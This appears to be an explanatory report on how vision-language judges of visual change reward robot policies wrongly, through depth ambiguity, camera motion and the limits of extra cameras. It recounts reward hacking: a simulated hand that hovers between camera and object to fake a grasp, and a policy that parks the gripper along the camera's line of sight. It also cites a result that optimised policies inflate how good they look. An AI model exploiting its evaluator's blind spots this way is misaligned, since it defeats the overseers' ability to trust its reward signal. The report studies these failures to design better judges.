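# When a judge of visual change rewards movement toward the wrong goal

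## What does it mean to judge change, and how can the judgment go wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. When a robot works in front of a camera, the reward can come from a judge that compares images from before and after an action and decides whether the task has moved forward. The judge can be a person but is now more often a trained model, and the robot learns from its judgments even when they are wrong.

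Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup while one camera films the table from the front. In the earlier picture, the gripper (the hand at the end of the robot's arm) is well to the left of the cup. In the later picture, its fingers appear on either side of the cup. Most people would say that the robot has nearly grasped it, but the gripper may be 20 centimetres closer to the camera than the cup is, so that its fingers would miss the cup when they closed.

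A simulated robot once learned to do almost exactly this. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment in which people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip closer to the goal, while an algorithm fitted a reward function to their choices and trained the robot on it. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters estimate depth, which fixed this particular case. The raters were comparing two separate attempts, but comparing before and after through the same camera would have had the same problem, because the images lacked depth.

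A policy is the learned rule by which an agent chooses its actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In a simulator, a programmer can compute the reward from the exact positions of objects. Those positions aren't directly available on a real table, but a trained model, called a reward model, can supply the reward instead. Many recent reward models build on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, so the same model can judge different tasks, such as "put the cup on the shelf" and "fold the towel".

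*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 reward models by the question their output answers, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two things is better. The most important division for this report is between state judges and change judges. A state judge scores one observation or a whole execution, and its task does not include identifying what changed. A change judge compares an earlier observation with a later one to determine whether the task advanced, stalled or went back. Subtracting two scores from a state judge also gives a number for the change, but the judge never received the two images together.

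### How a comparison becomes a reward

One route uses comparisons to train a separate reward model. In the design of Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, the robot's camera images pile up in a store while it practises. The program draws two of them at random and gives them to a VLM with a short description of the goal. The VLM first describes how well each image meets the goal and then names the better one, or answers that it cannot tell, in which case the program drops the pair. From the remaining labels another network learns to give every single image o a score r(o), such that

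P(o₂ preferred to o₁) = exp r(o₂) / (exp r(o₁) + exp r(o₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn rankings into scores. Equal scores mean an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels, and r(o) is then the reward the policy receives at every step.

The robot's reward comes from a model that scores each state on its own, without comparing it to another. This model is trained on the VLM's comparisons, so if the VLM consistently makes the same mistake, the model learns to keep giving a certain kind of image a high score. The VLM isn't strictly judging change either, because the two images it compares come from arbitrary moments, often from different attempts.

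In the three tasks with a simulated robot arm, Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in the images so that the VLM would focus on the object. This was sensible, but it meant that no gripper could pass in front of anything, so the good results on those tasks are not evidence about the error in the cup example. Wang and colleagues also checked the VLM's labels against the simulator's own measure of progress. Labels were most often wrong or undecided when the two images were close together in progress. The VLMs involved (Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V) are long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the error rates. The trend still matters because a judge that rewards every step has to compare such near-identical pairs.

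The other approach keeps using the comparison during training and rewards each step directly. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a change judge called VLAC. Its prompt contains two images, the task, and the question of "whether the second image is closer to achieving task objectives" than the first. VLAC outputs a number, positive for closer and negative for further away, which is the reward for that step. On four tasks with real robots, policies trained this way went from about 30 to about 90 percent success within 200 attempts.

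VLAC learned to tell forward from backward change using elapsed time. All its training recordings show successful, efficient executions. For two frames i and i + Δt of a recording with T frames, the label is Δt / (T − i), the share of the remaining time that has passed. Between frames 40 and 70 of a 100-frame recording, the label is 30/60, or 0.5. Reversed pairs supply the negative examples. The label is zero if less than about 1 percent of the picture has changed, and also in the small share of examples where Zhai and colleagues deliberately attached the wrong task description. The model therefore mostly learns to recognise whether the second image looks like a later moment of a successful recording. This coincides with progress on such recordings, but a robot that is still learning produces many moments for which no successful recording exists.

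*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies less on elapsed time. Annotators mark the frames where one sub-task ends and the next begins, and each sub-task counts for an equal share of the total progress. The judge receives images of the start, the goal, and the situation before and after the change, each from several cameras, and returns a "hop" between −1 and 1. A positive hop is a fraction of the distance still to go, and a negative hop is a fraction of the distance already covered, so progress stays between 0 and 1 however many hops are chained. For example, from a progress of 0.6, a hop of +0.5 leads to 0.8 and a hop of −0.5 leads back to 0.3. Tan and colleagues average this running total with two direct comparisons, one against the start and one against the goal.

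The robot's reward comes from the averaged progress Φ, not directly from the hop. Φ serves as a potential, a number assigned to each state so that differences between successive states can be used as rewards. The reward for a step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount slightly below 1, plus a bonus of 1 on completion. On the real robots, the bonus is given when Φ reaches 0.95, so the same judge determines both the step rewards and when the task counts as finished.

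### Why people ask about change

A judge of change needs no absolute scale. Calling a half-folded shirt 50 percent done requires deciding what 0 and 100 mean and how much each fold is worth, but two pictures are enough to say that the shirt is further along than a moment ago. The pair supplies the reference, as Liang and colleagues put it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, add that models usually compare alternatives more reliably than they assign absolute scores. RL-VLM-F gives some direct evidence for this. On all seven of its tasks, rewards learned from a VLM's preferences beat rewards learned from the same VLM's raw scores. For opening a drawer, the raw scores were nearly all zero, and the reward model trained on them learned to predict zero throughout.

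Comparing two pictures also cancels the effect of the unchanged background. Two pictures of the same table taken a second apart share the lighting, the clutter and the odd camera angle, so these affect the judge's assessment of both pictures equally. The remaining difference is mostly due to the robot, but only if the camera stays still.

However, a comparison of neighbouring moments can miss what happened long before. Zhang and colleagues also warn that errors build up when a system infers total progress from a chain of pairwise judgments.

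### When credit is wrong

Write s for the true state of the world before an action and s′ for the state after it: where the arm, the cup and everything else really are. The judge receives only images, o = h(s) and o′ = h(s′), where h stands for the camera. Let D(s) be the distance that remains to the completed task, which is zero once the task is done. True progress means that D(s′) is smaller than D(s). The judge returns a number J(o, o′), positive if it finds progress. Wrong credit occurs when

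J(o, o′) > 0 although D(s′) ≥ D(s).

If D has stayed the same, the credit is unmet, because the gripper moved across the picture but is as far from a grasp as before. If D has grown, the credit is reversed, and the robot is rewarded for making things worse. Both are wrong credit, but reversed credit can train a policy to undo its own work.

D measures how much of the task is left, which can differ from the distance between gripper and cup. A robot with a bad grip may have to let go and back off before it tries again, and backing off then brings completion nearer. Liang and colleagues point out that existing progress measures disagree about this step. A measure based on resemblance to the goal can score it as a setback, while one based on elapsed time can score it as progress whether or not it serves any purpose. D therefore has to be fixed before anyone can call a judgment wrong. Reasonable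 people may fix it differently for long tasks with several possible orders of work, though there is little room for dispute in the case of the cup.

Some wrong credit is unavoidable, however good the judge. Suppose two different states after the action produce the same image o′, but the task is nearer completion in one and further from it in the other. J(o, o′) gives both states the same score. A positive score rewards the bad state, and a zero or negative score withholds credit from the good one. A more intelligent judge would do no better, because the images don't contain the information needed to tell the states apart. Often, though, the image does contain a clue. A gripper that has moved toward the camera looks somewhat larger, and a judge that ignores its size makes an error that a more skilled judge could avoid. Adding information to the image, as the white lines in OpenAI's simulation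 do, helps with both problems, while a better model helps only when the image already contains a clue.

For a judge whose verdict amounts to a difference between two estimates, the error can be located exactly. Let e(s) be the amount by which the judge underestimates the remaining distance in state s. Its credit for a step is then

[D(s) − D(s′)] + [e(s′) − e(s)],

the true progress plus the growth of its own error. A mistake of constant size cancels, which is the advantage of comparing. But if there was no true progress, the whole credit comes from the second bracket: the robot earns its reward by moving to a state that the judge misjudges more generously than the last. Real change judges need not be consistent enough to fit this formula, though those that keep a running total of progress come close.

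Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a result about training in a related setting. Their judges are people who compare whole trajectories (so they count as state judges) and who see only observations, while the policy has access to the full state. They call the amount by which a trajectory looks better than it is its overestimation error. If training finds the policy that looks best, but another policy is truly the best, the trained policy must inflate its appearance relative to the best one, accept a worse true result to make a good impression, or both. This is because the trained policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is worse, so the difference between how good it looks and how good it is must be greater than for the best policy. The same reasoning holds for any score computed from images, including the summed rewards from a change judge,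 as long as training finds the highest-scoring policy.

Change judges also give wrong credit in practice. When Tan and colleagues used their judge on unfamiliar real-world tasks without first adapting it to a demonstration, it sometimes gave positive rewards to poor actions and negative rewards to good ones. The trained policies' average success rate fell from 85.0 to 63.2 percent. Because the two kinds of mistake occurred together, we cannot attribute the drop to wrong credit alone.

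### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some wrong credits do more harm than others. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separate random noise from systematic error. Random noise may depend on whether an answer is right or wrong, but not on anything else about the answer. Systematic error depends on the answer itself, so a model can learn to produce answers that trigger it. They trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Moderate random noise mostly slowed learning. A checker that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one did more damage. By about step 50 nearly every attempt earned a reward, which left little to learn from, and performance levelled off too low. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ruined the model, although such answers were rare at the start.

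Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and also concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A trigger that worked only half the time, for example, went unexploited. All this evidence concerns language models and mostly checkers of text, so it applies to visual judges only by analogy. Closer evidence comes from *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which found that when VLMs provide the rewards for agents, rewarding failures lowers the final training score more than overlooking successes does. That paper studies VLM rewards in general, not judges of change specifically.

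The analogy is worrying because visual errors tend to be systematic. With a fixed camera, the same arm pose produces nearly the same image every time. If the judge misjudges that image once, it will probably do so again, and the policy can repeat the error by returning to the pose. Occasional errors caused by a flickering lamp are much less serious because the policy doesn't control the lamp.

Three sources of such error recur. The first is the look-alike state, which resembles the goal or a step toward it but does not satisfy the task. For example, the robot lifts the wrong cup, or sets the right one down beside the shelf. The picture may well contain all the information needed, but the judge fails to check it against the instruction. The second is camera motion. A camera that shifts or rides on the arm can change the picture even when the state of the task has not changed. Zhai and colleagues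 list sensitivity to viewpoint and limited geometric precision among the weaknesses of general-purpose VLMs as judges.

The remaining source of error is depth. A camera records an object's direction, but its distance only indirectly. A gripper anywhere on the line from the lens to the cup therefore overlaps the cup in the image. The image distance between them, in pixels, can shrink to zero while the real gap stays at 20 centimetres or widens.

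## How can an object get closer in the image while moving away in space?

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. The usual description of this step, the pinhole model, treats the camera as a dark box with a tiny hole in the front. Light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through the hole and lands at one spot on the back wall. Let X be a point's distance to the right of the hole, Y its height above the hole, and Z its depth, meaning how far it lies straight ahead. The point then appears in the picture at

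u = fX/Z and v = fY/Z,

where u and v count pixels to the right of and above the picture's centre. The focal length f, also in pixels here, is a fixed property of the camera and sets the scale. Dividing by Z makes distant things look small.

The division also loses the depth. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same positive number leaves u and v unchanged, so all the points on a line of sight, a straight line from the hole into the scene, share one pixel. The picture shows only the nearest opaque point on each line.

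### One step, two distances

In this example, a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and the target is one metre straight ahead of it, at (0, 0, 1.0). A gripper starts at (0.10, 0, 1.0), 10 centimetres to the right of the target at the same depth. In the image, it appears 500 × 0.10 / 1.0 = 50 pixels from the target. The gripper then moves to (0.02, 0, 0.70), almost in line with the target but 30 centimetres nearer the camera, and appears 500 × 0.02 / 0.70 ≈ 14 pixels away. The image distance has fallen by more than two thirds, but the real distance has tripled from 0.10 m to √(0.02² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.30 m. If the gripper only has to reach the target, a judge that goes by image distance rewards this step when it should penalize it.

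The sideways movement narrows the gap in the image, and the movement toward the camera slightly widens it again. At the old depth, a gripper 2 centimetres to the side would have appeared only 10 pixels from the target. Moving away from the camera narrows the gap. If the gripper backs off from (0.10, 0, 1.0) to (0.10, 0, 1.5), with no sideways movement, the image distance falls from 50 to 33 pixels while the real distance grows to 0.51 m.

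If the target's position is known, a single picture sets a lower limit on the gripper's real distance from it. The gripper lies somewhere on the camera's line of sight through it, so it can't be closer to the target than the nearest point on that line. A clear gap in the picture therefore proves that the two are apart. In the first example, the lower limit falls from 10 centimetres to just under 3. The picture sets no upper limit, so the gripper and target can overlap in it without touching. A judge needs other evidence of depth before it can safely approve a grasp.

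### Clues to depth, and whether models use them

Size is one such clue. A gripper 8 centimetres wide covers 40 pixels at a depth of 1.0 m and 57 pixels at 0.70 m. A change judge receives both pictures, so it can infer from the growth that the gripper has come 30 percent nearer the camera, as long as the gripper hasn't turned. A state judge with only the later picture would need the gripper's actual width to estimate its depth. This gives change judges an advantage in principle. But the growth gives only the ratio of the gripper's new depth to its old one, and the judge still has to estimate the target's depth.

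Vision-language models often handle such clues badly. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. The objects' apparent size and height in the image matched their true depth in some pictures and conflicted with it in others. Models of different families and sizes shifted toward the misleading cues. Even when a model answered wrongly, the correct order could often still be read from its internal representation of the two objects. Strengthening that internal signal corrected some answers without retraining.

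Height in the image is a particularly bad guide to how far away a robot's gripper is. On a table filmed from slightly above, things further back appear higher in the picture, and *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that several families of models use height as a stand-in for distance. But a gripper moves through the air. When it hovers above the near edge of the table, it can appear as high in the picture as a cup standing further back, and a judge that relies on height would place the two at the same distance.

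*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts affect recent models. It uses rendered scenes and statements about five spatial relations, and the flat picture suggests the right answer for exactly half of the statements. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, were 18 to 37 percentage points less accurate on the other half. The gap shrinks to between 7 and 29 points when two relations are excluded because borderline cases or hidden objects made the comparison less clear. When the models received the objects' coordinates as numbers, they answered 99 to 100 percent correctly, so they could do the geometry once they had the layout.

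Dan also had the models draw maps of the scenes from above. The maps mostly kept the order of objects in depth but shortened the distances. This error alone can produce wrong credit. Suppose a judge perceives sideways distances correctly but shrinks all depth differences by the same factor. In the gripper example, it would still report progress if it perceived the 30-centimetre depth gap as less than about 10 centimetres, a third of its true size. Whether current change judges shrink depth that much is unknown. All three studies tested single pictures, so they concern state judges and don't show how well a model would use the gripper's growth between two pictures.

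### The simulated hand of 2017

People can make the same mistake. The raters in OpenAI's grasping experiment approved a robot hand that was only in front of the object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method behind the experiment but doesn't report the grasping task. Raters compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could also call a tie, and the program dropped any pair they said they couldn't judge. Since they compared separate attempts, they count as state judges.

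The method had some protection against human error, but not against this kind. A hand exactly in front of an object looks like a grasp, so raters had no reason to answer that they couldn't tell. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random, which allows for slips of attention. But the error from a camera angle is systematic, so more answers from the same angle would only have confirmed it.

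The way the program chose clips could have made the problem worse. It trained several reward predictors and preferred to show people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. If all the predictors had learned to score the false grasp highly, they would have disagreed little about it, and people would have been less likely to be shown it again. It is unknown whether this happened in the grasping experiment.

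*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in machine learning, attributes the false grasps to the single viewpoint. The geometry supports this explanation, though OpenAI's remedy was to add depth cues to the scene rather than a second viewpoint. Neither account reports how often false grasps occurred before or after the remedy. The case shows that a policy can learn this behaviour from human judgments, but not how often to expect it.

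### A policy trained with one camera

A 2025 student project at Stanford University measured a similar case in FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a red ball. The judge was Gemma-3 27B, an open VLM from Google. Before any training, the students placed the gripper at various positions and compared the judge's rewards with the true distance to the ball. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward rose perfectly in step with closeness, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and ball lay side by side in a plane facing the camera, 0.1 for random placements, and −0.2 when one lay behind the other along the viewing direction.

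The students then trained a policy on these rewards and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80 percent of the final gripper positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the ball. The policy succeeded, meaning the gripper ended within 0.05 metres of the ball, in only 7 percent of the tests. The discussion in the students' report puts the success rate at 0 percent, but the 7 percent figure is more credible because it appears in both the results and the conclusion.

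The location of the misses is better evidence than the success rate. A policy that had failed to learn would have left the gripper scattered around the ball, but these misses lined up with the camera. The camera looked diagonally across the simulator's two horizontal axes, and the gripper's errors along those axes had a correlation of 0.90, as the geometry predicts. The report also gives correlations of 0.39 and −0.49 between these errors and the error in height. No set of points can have all three correlations, so at least one figure must be a misprint. The misprint doesn't undermine the main finding, because the corridor is also visible in the plotted positions.

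The policy was almost certainly trained by a state judge rather than a change judge. The report describes both absolute rewards, where the model scores a single image, and relative rewards, where it compares an earlier image with a later one and answers "progress", "no change" or "regression". The only FetchReach prompt in the appendix is for an absolute reward.

Under that prompt, Gemma was instructed to return the negative distance in pixels between gripper and ball. The prompt also included the rule that a ball out of sight must be behind the gripper, and that the gripper was then probably close. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would have given the highest score to every gripper position on the line of sight between the camera and the ball. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a policy does with a reward for image distance, but weaker evidence that Gemma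 couldn't judge depth, because it wasn't asked to. Gemma wasn't very good at measuring pixels either. In a plane facing the camera, pixel distance is proportional to real distance, so accurate answers would have given a correlation close to 1 instead of 0.6.

The result should apply to any change judge that relies on image distance. Such a judge would reward each step that narrowed the gap in the picture, until the gripper reached the line of sight through the ball. The gripper could then slide along that line without changing its reward, so the policy would not learn to favor the ball over any other point on the line. A change judge that took account of the gripper's growing size in the image could do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

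### What a second camera adds

Return to the target at (0, 0, 1.0) and put a second camera one metre to its right, at the same depth and pointing at it. For this camera, the direction that the front camera loses runs across the picture. With the same focal length, the step from before gives these distances:

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Real distance | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Image distance, front camera | 50 pixels | 14 pixels |
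| Image distance, side camera | 0 pixels | 153 pixels |

The side camera shows that the progress was false. Used alone, it would have been just as misleading about the starting position, where the gripper was 10 centimetres from the target but directly in front of it from that camera's viewpoint. Each camera misses separation along its own line of sight, which the other camera records.

Hespanha, Dodds and colleagues (1999), in *What Tasks Can Be Performed with an Uncalibrated Stereo Vision System?*, prove that, in general, two points that coincide in both cameras' pictures also coincide in space. If the gripper coincides with the target in the first picture, it lies somewhere on the first camera's line of sight to the target. If it also coincides with the target in the second picture, it lies on the second camera's line of sight too, and the two lines meet only at the target. This works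 even if nobody knows exactly where the cameras are or what their focal lengths are. The only exception is a target on the straight line through both cameras, because the two lines of sight are then the same. The proof also assumes that measurements are exact and that both points are in view of both cameras.

Two views can confirm that the gripper has arrived, but a change judge has to decide whether it has come closer. That means comparing two distances in space, which, as Hespanha and colleagues point out, does require accurate knowledge of the cameras. In the table, one image distance fell by 36 pixels and the other rose by 153, so adding the changes happens to give the right answer. If the side camera had been five metres away, its image distance would have grown to only 30 pixels. The total over both pictures would have fallen from 50 to 44, and a judge that added up pixels would again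 have wrongly rewarded the step.

The Stanford students instead ran many copies of the simulation in parallel and gave the judge a front view in half of them and a side view in the other half. They call this randomizing the camera, though they used only two viewpoints. The success rate rose from 7 to 41 percent, 95 percent of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the ball, and the corridor disappeared.

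Each judgment in this arrangement used only one of the two pictures. A gripper stopped in front of the ball still got a high reward from the front camera, but a low one from the side camera. As long as the policy doesn't know which camera is in use, it gets the best average reward at the point where the two lines of sight meet. The remedy therefore lowered the average reward for the false solution without making the judge any better at depth. More than half of the attempts still missed the ball, perhaps because Gemma's pixel measurements were so rough. The evidence comes from one environment and a few runs, since training on this task took about 35 hours. The students doubt that the remedy would work in many other settings.

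### When a second camera does not help

A second camera doesn't help while something blocks its view, and the robot's own arm often does. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show this in *AnyviewMeter* with a simulated robot stacking cubes, where the arm hides the stack from one camera but not from another. They also note that a cube resting on another can look much like a cube standing behind it. If the arm blocks the only view that distinguishes the two, the remaining image is as ambiguous as it would be without a second camera.

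A careful judge would then decline to answer, but current judges rarely can. None of the judges that Liang and colleagues tested could report that the evidence was insufficient. The tests used 1,117 videos of real robots, and more than a third of the single-camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence about the task. When the views showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared two moments still reported progress. These results concern change judges directly, unlike the FetchReach result. The FetchReach prompt included a similar mistake by design, an instruction to treat a hidden ball as a close one.

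The second camera also has to look from a clearly different direction. Suppose the gripper is exactly in front of the target in the first picture, with the gripper at depth Z and the target at depth Z₀. A second camera stands a distance b to the side and points the same way. In its picture, the gap between gripper and target is

f · b · (1/Z − 1/Z₀)

pixels. With a focal length of 500 pixels and depths of 0.70 and 1.0 m, cameras half a metre apart produce a gap of 107 pixels. Cameras 5 centimetres apart produce a gap of 11 pixels, less than the 14 that looked like near contact in the first example. A judge that estimates positions only roughly would miss it. Two cameras facing each other across the table have the same weakness for a target midway between them, because that target lies on the line that Hespanha and colleagues exclude. A camera on the robot's wrist usually offers a different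 direction, but it moves with the arm, which causes problems of its own.

Two good views help only if the judge can combine them, which requires recognising the same object in both, and the models of 2025 were poor at this. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,708 multiple-choice questions about robot scenes filmed from several angles. People answered 91 percent correctly, GPT-5 answered 56 percent, and Gemma-3 27B, the FetchReach judge, answered 21 percent, about what guessing would give. On the questions about matching an object across views, GPT-5 scored 29 percent and people 95 percent. We can't infer much about current models from these older ones, but the scores suggest that the students' arrangement suited Gemma well, because it never had to combine two views.

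More recent judges can use extra cameras under some conditions. Liang and colleagues found that judges with a separate input for each camera, including the change judge Robo-Dopamine, improved when they received more views. A judge that received all the views tiled into one frame did not improve. Choosing a different primary camera also changed the direction of the verdict more often than repeating the same query did. A judge that relies mainly on its primary view can still give wrong credit when the gripper moves along that camera's line of sight.

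Scoring each view separately and averaging the results can be less accurate than using one good view. Tu and colleagues tested this with Robometer, a state judge that estimates how far along a task is. On a simulated task of picking up a cube, its estimates from the best single camera correlated with true progress at 0.79. Averaging them with the worst camera's estimates lowered the correlation to 0.43, and averaging over all five cameras gave 0.50. Processing the views jointly worked much better in their tests, which is why some newer reward models do so.

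## When does moving the camera look like moving the task forward?

Some agents control their own view, and therefore what the judge sees. Examples are robots with a camera on the wrist or in the head, delivery robots, and video game characters. If an unfinished task looks more finished from a certain angle, a policy can earn reward by finding that angle.

When the camera moves, the background also changes between the two pictures, so a judge of visual change has to work out how much of the difference comes from the camera and how much from the task.

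### Size, centring and alignment

Moving the camera toward an object makes the object larger in the picture. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a box 10 centimetres wide covers 50 pixels at 1 metre and 100 pixels at half a metre. At 1 metre, doubling the focal length by zooming in also takes the box from 50 to 100 pixels, without bringing the camera any closer. A judge that treats a larger target as a nearer one would reward both the movement and the zoom. Few wrist cameras have a zoom lens, but software that crops and enlarges the picture has the same effect.

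The rest of the scene can show whether the camera moved forward or zoomed. Suppose an identical box stands 2 metres from the camera's starting point, where it covers 25 pixels. When the camera moves half a metre forward, the far box grows only to 33 pixels, whereas the zoom doubles it to 50. In *When Left Is Right?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that a zoom enlarges everything at the same rate, while a forward movement enlarges each thing at a rate inversely proportional to its depth. If everything in view lies at one depth, the two are indistinguishable at that instant. A wrist camera pointed straight down at flat objects on a table is close to this case.

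Turning the camera changes where things appear in the frame. With a focal length of 500 pixels, an object 20 degrees to the side of the viewing direction appears 500 × tan 20° ≈ 182 pixels from the centre. Turning the camera 20 degrees toward the object puts it in the middle of the frame but brings it no closer to the camera or to anything else. A judge that has learned to associate a centred target with success could score this as progress.

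Turning the camera can't make two separate objects overlap in the image, though. Objects overlap only if they share a line of sight, and neither turning the camera about its pinhole nor zooming moves those lines. The camera has to change position to line up objects at different depths.

A sidestep can do this. Take one object at (0, 1.0) and another at (0.2, 2.0), where the numbers give the sideways position and the depth in metres. The camera starts at (0, 0) and moves to the left without turning:

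| Camera position | Near object, pixels right of centre | Far object, pixels right of centre | Gap in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50 | 50 pixels |
| 0.1 m to the left | 50 | 75 | 25 pixels |
| 0.2 m to the left | 100 | 100 | 0 pixels |
| 0.3 m to the left | 150 | 125 | 25 pixels |

Once the camera has moved 0.2 metres, the gap in the picture has closed, but the objects haven't moved and are still 1.02 metres apart. The near object shifts twice as far across the picture as the far one because it is half as far away, an effect called parallax. If the near object is a cup and the far one is the tray it belongs on, the picture now shows the cup in front of the tray instead of beside it, which can look much like a cup on a tray.

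In this example both objects also drift 50 pixels or more to the right, which might alert a judge. Keeping the cup centred removes that clue. If the camera turns about 11 degrees to the right after the sidestep, the cup returns to the middle of the picture at almost its original size, and the tray now appears where the cup is. It then looks as though someone moved the tray. Only the shift in the rest of the background shows that the camera moved.

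A judge can also mistake a sideways camera movement for a turn. Turning the camera 11 degrees to the right shifts the middle of the picture by 100 pixels. Moving it 0.2 metres sideways shifts everything at a depth of 1 metre by the same amount. According to the derivation by Cheng and colleagues, the two movements look nearly the same close to the centre of the picture when depth varies little. Depth differences, distortions further from the centre, or direct information about the camera's position can distinguish them. Many robots could provide that position information, because their joint angles determine where a wrist camera is and where it points, but the prompt of the change judge VLAC doesn't include it.

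### When approaching the target is real progress

A camera movement deserves credit if it reduces D, the remaining distance to the completed task. If a robot has to drive to a door, D is the length of the remaining route. The camera travels with the robot, so a door that grows in the picture is good evidence of progress, as long as the camera hasn't zoomed and no barrier blocks the way. Turning toward the door doesn't shorten the route, although some navigation rewards give credit for it.

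If a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, D depends on where the cup is relative to the shelf. Leaning the head camera toward the shelf makes the shelf look larger but doesn't bring the cup nearer to it, so that step shouldn't earn credit. In a few tasks, such as reading a label, getting a better view is the goal, so turning the camera can be real progress.

A wrist camera is harder to classify because it is attached to the gripper. While the robot reaches for the cup, a growing cup usually means that the gripper is getting closer. Once the gripper holds the cup, the cup moves with the camera and stays at about the same place in the picture, while the shelf grows as the arm approaches it. But the shelf grows in the same way if the gripper has dropped the cup on the way, so the judge can give credit for progress that hasn't happened. To avoid this, the judge would have to check at every step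 that the cup is still in the gripper, and the fingers may hide it.

### Falling image error and a retreating camera

Control engineers faced a similar problem long before robots had VLM judges. In image-based visual servoing, from which Cheng and colleagues borrow some of their mathematics, a robot steers its camera by the difference between the current picture and a goal picture. A program tracks a few marked points, measures how far each one is from its place in the goal picture, and uses a matrix to predict how small camera movements will shift the points. It then chooses the movement that best moves every point straight toward its place in the goal picture. The program has no trained judge, but it reduces image distance, as a policy would if its judge rewarded smaller gaps in the picture.

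The classic difficulty arises when the camera only has to rotate by 180 degrees. Suppose it looks straight down from half a metre at four dots on the corners of a square, each 10 centimetres from the square's centre. With a focal length of 500 pixels, each dot appears 100 pixels from the middle of the picture. The goal picture shows the square after half a turn, so each dot's goal position is where the opposite dot is now, 200 pixels away on a straight line through the middle.

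The program therefore looks for a camera movement that sends all four dots toward the middle. Rotating the camera, which is the right solution, would carry the dots around a circle. At the start, that motion is at right angles to the straight lines to their goals, so a small rotation brings the dots hardly any closer. Backing away from the table shrinks the whole square and moves every dot straight toward the middle, exactly as required, so the camera backs away without rotating. The dots still have to cross the middle afterwards, and the program backs the camera away again.

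At a height of 1 metre, each dot is 50 pixels from the middle of the image and 150 pixels from its goal. At 2 metres, it is 25 pixels from the middle and 125 from its goal. The image error keeps falling as the camera retreats, but it can never drop below 100 pixels. The camera still needs the full half turn, and now it also has to come back down. A change judge that rewarded every fall in the total image error would reward the entire retreat, even though it moves the camera further from where it needs to be.

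Smaller rotations make the camera retreat temporarily. A straight path between two positions on a circle cuts across the circle. For a turn of 120 degrees, the middle of that path is half as far from the centre as its ends, so the camera has to be twice as far from the table halfway through. It then returns and reaches the goal, even though some of the approved steps moved it away from its final position. In other arrangements, the program can get stuck in a local minimum, where the total image error is not zero but every small movement would increase it.

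The program in this example measures every pixel correctly and has an accurate model of how camera movements shift the picture. More accurate vision would therefore not prevent the retreat, which happens because the program uses image distance to measure progress.

### Can models tell how the camera moved?

Most VLM judges don't compute image error explicitly, so they could in principle recognise a camera movement and discount it. Three sets of tests from 2026 measured only recognition, by having models name the camera's movement in a video clip. The models didn't judge the progress of a task, so the results concern perception rather than state judges or change judges.

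Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) made the simplest clips, in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They generated still scenes and slid or enlarged the picture to imitate a camera that turns or zooms. Models had to label each clip as left, right, up, down, zoom in or zoom out. Eight models scored between 14 and 24 percent, while guessing among the six answers gives 17 percent and people scored 98 percent. Nothing in the scenes moved, so moving objects can't explain the models' errors.

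Sethuraman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the camera's movement from the internal representations of one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. It was right 39 percent of the time at the vision stage and no more often at later stages. Unlike depth order in Zou and Marttinen's tests, camera motion left little trace in the representations that a better prompt could have brought out. However, the strongest model in this test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models do much better on related tests.

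*Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models and people with four-choice questions about camera movement. It uses about 1,400 real clips, mostly under 10 seconds long, and a further set of generated ones. The clips cover 17 classes, including a still camera and a camera that follows a subject. Averaged over the classes, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 68 percent of the questions about real clips correctly, GPT-5 62 percent, and people 93 percent. On the generated clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70 percent, GPT-5 65 percent, and people 98 percent.

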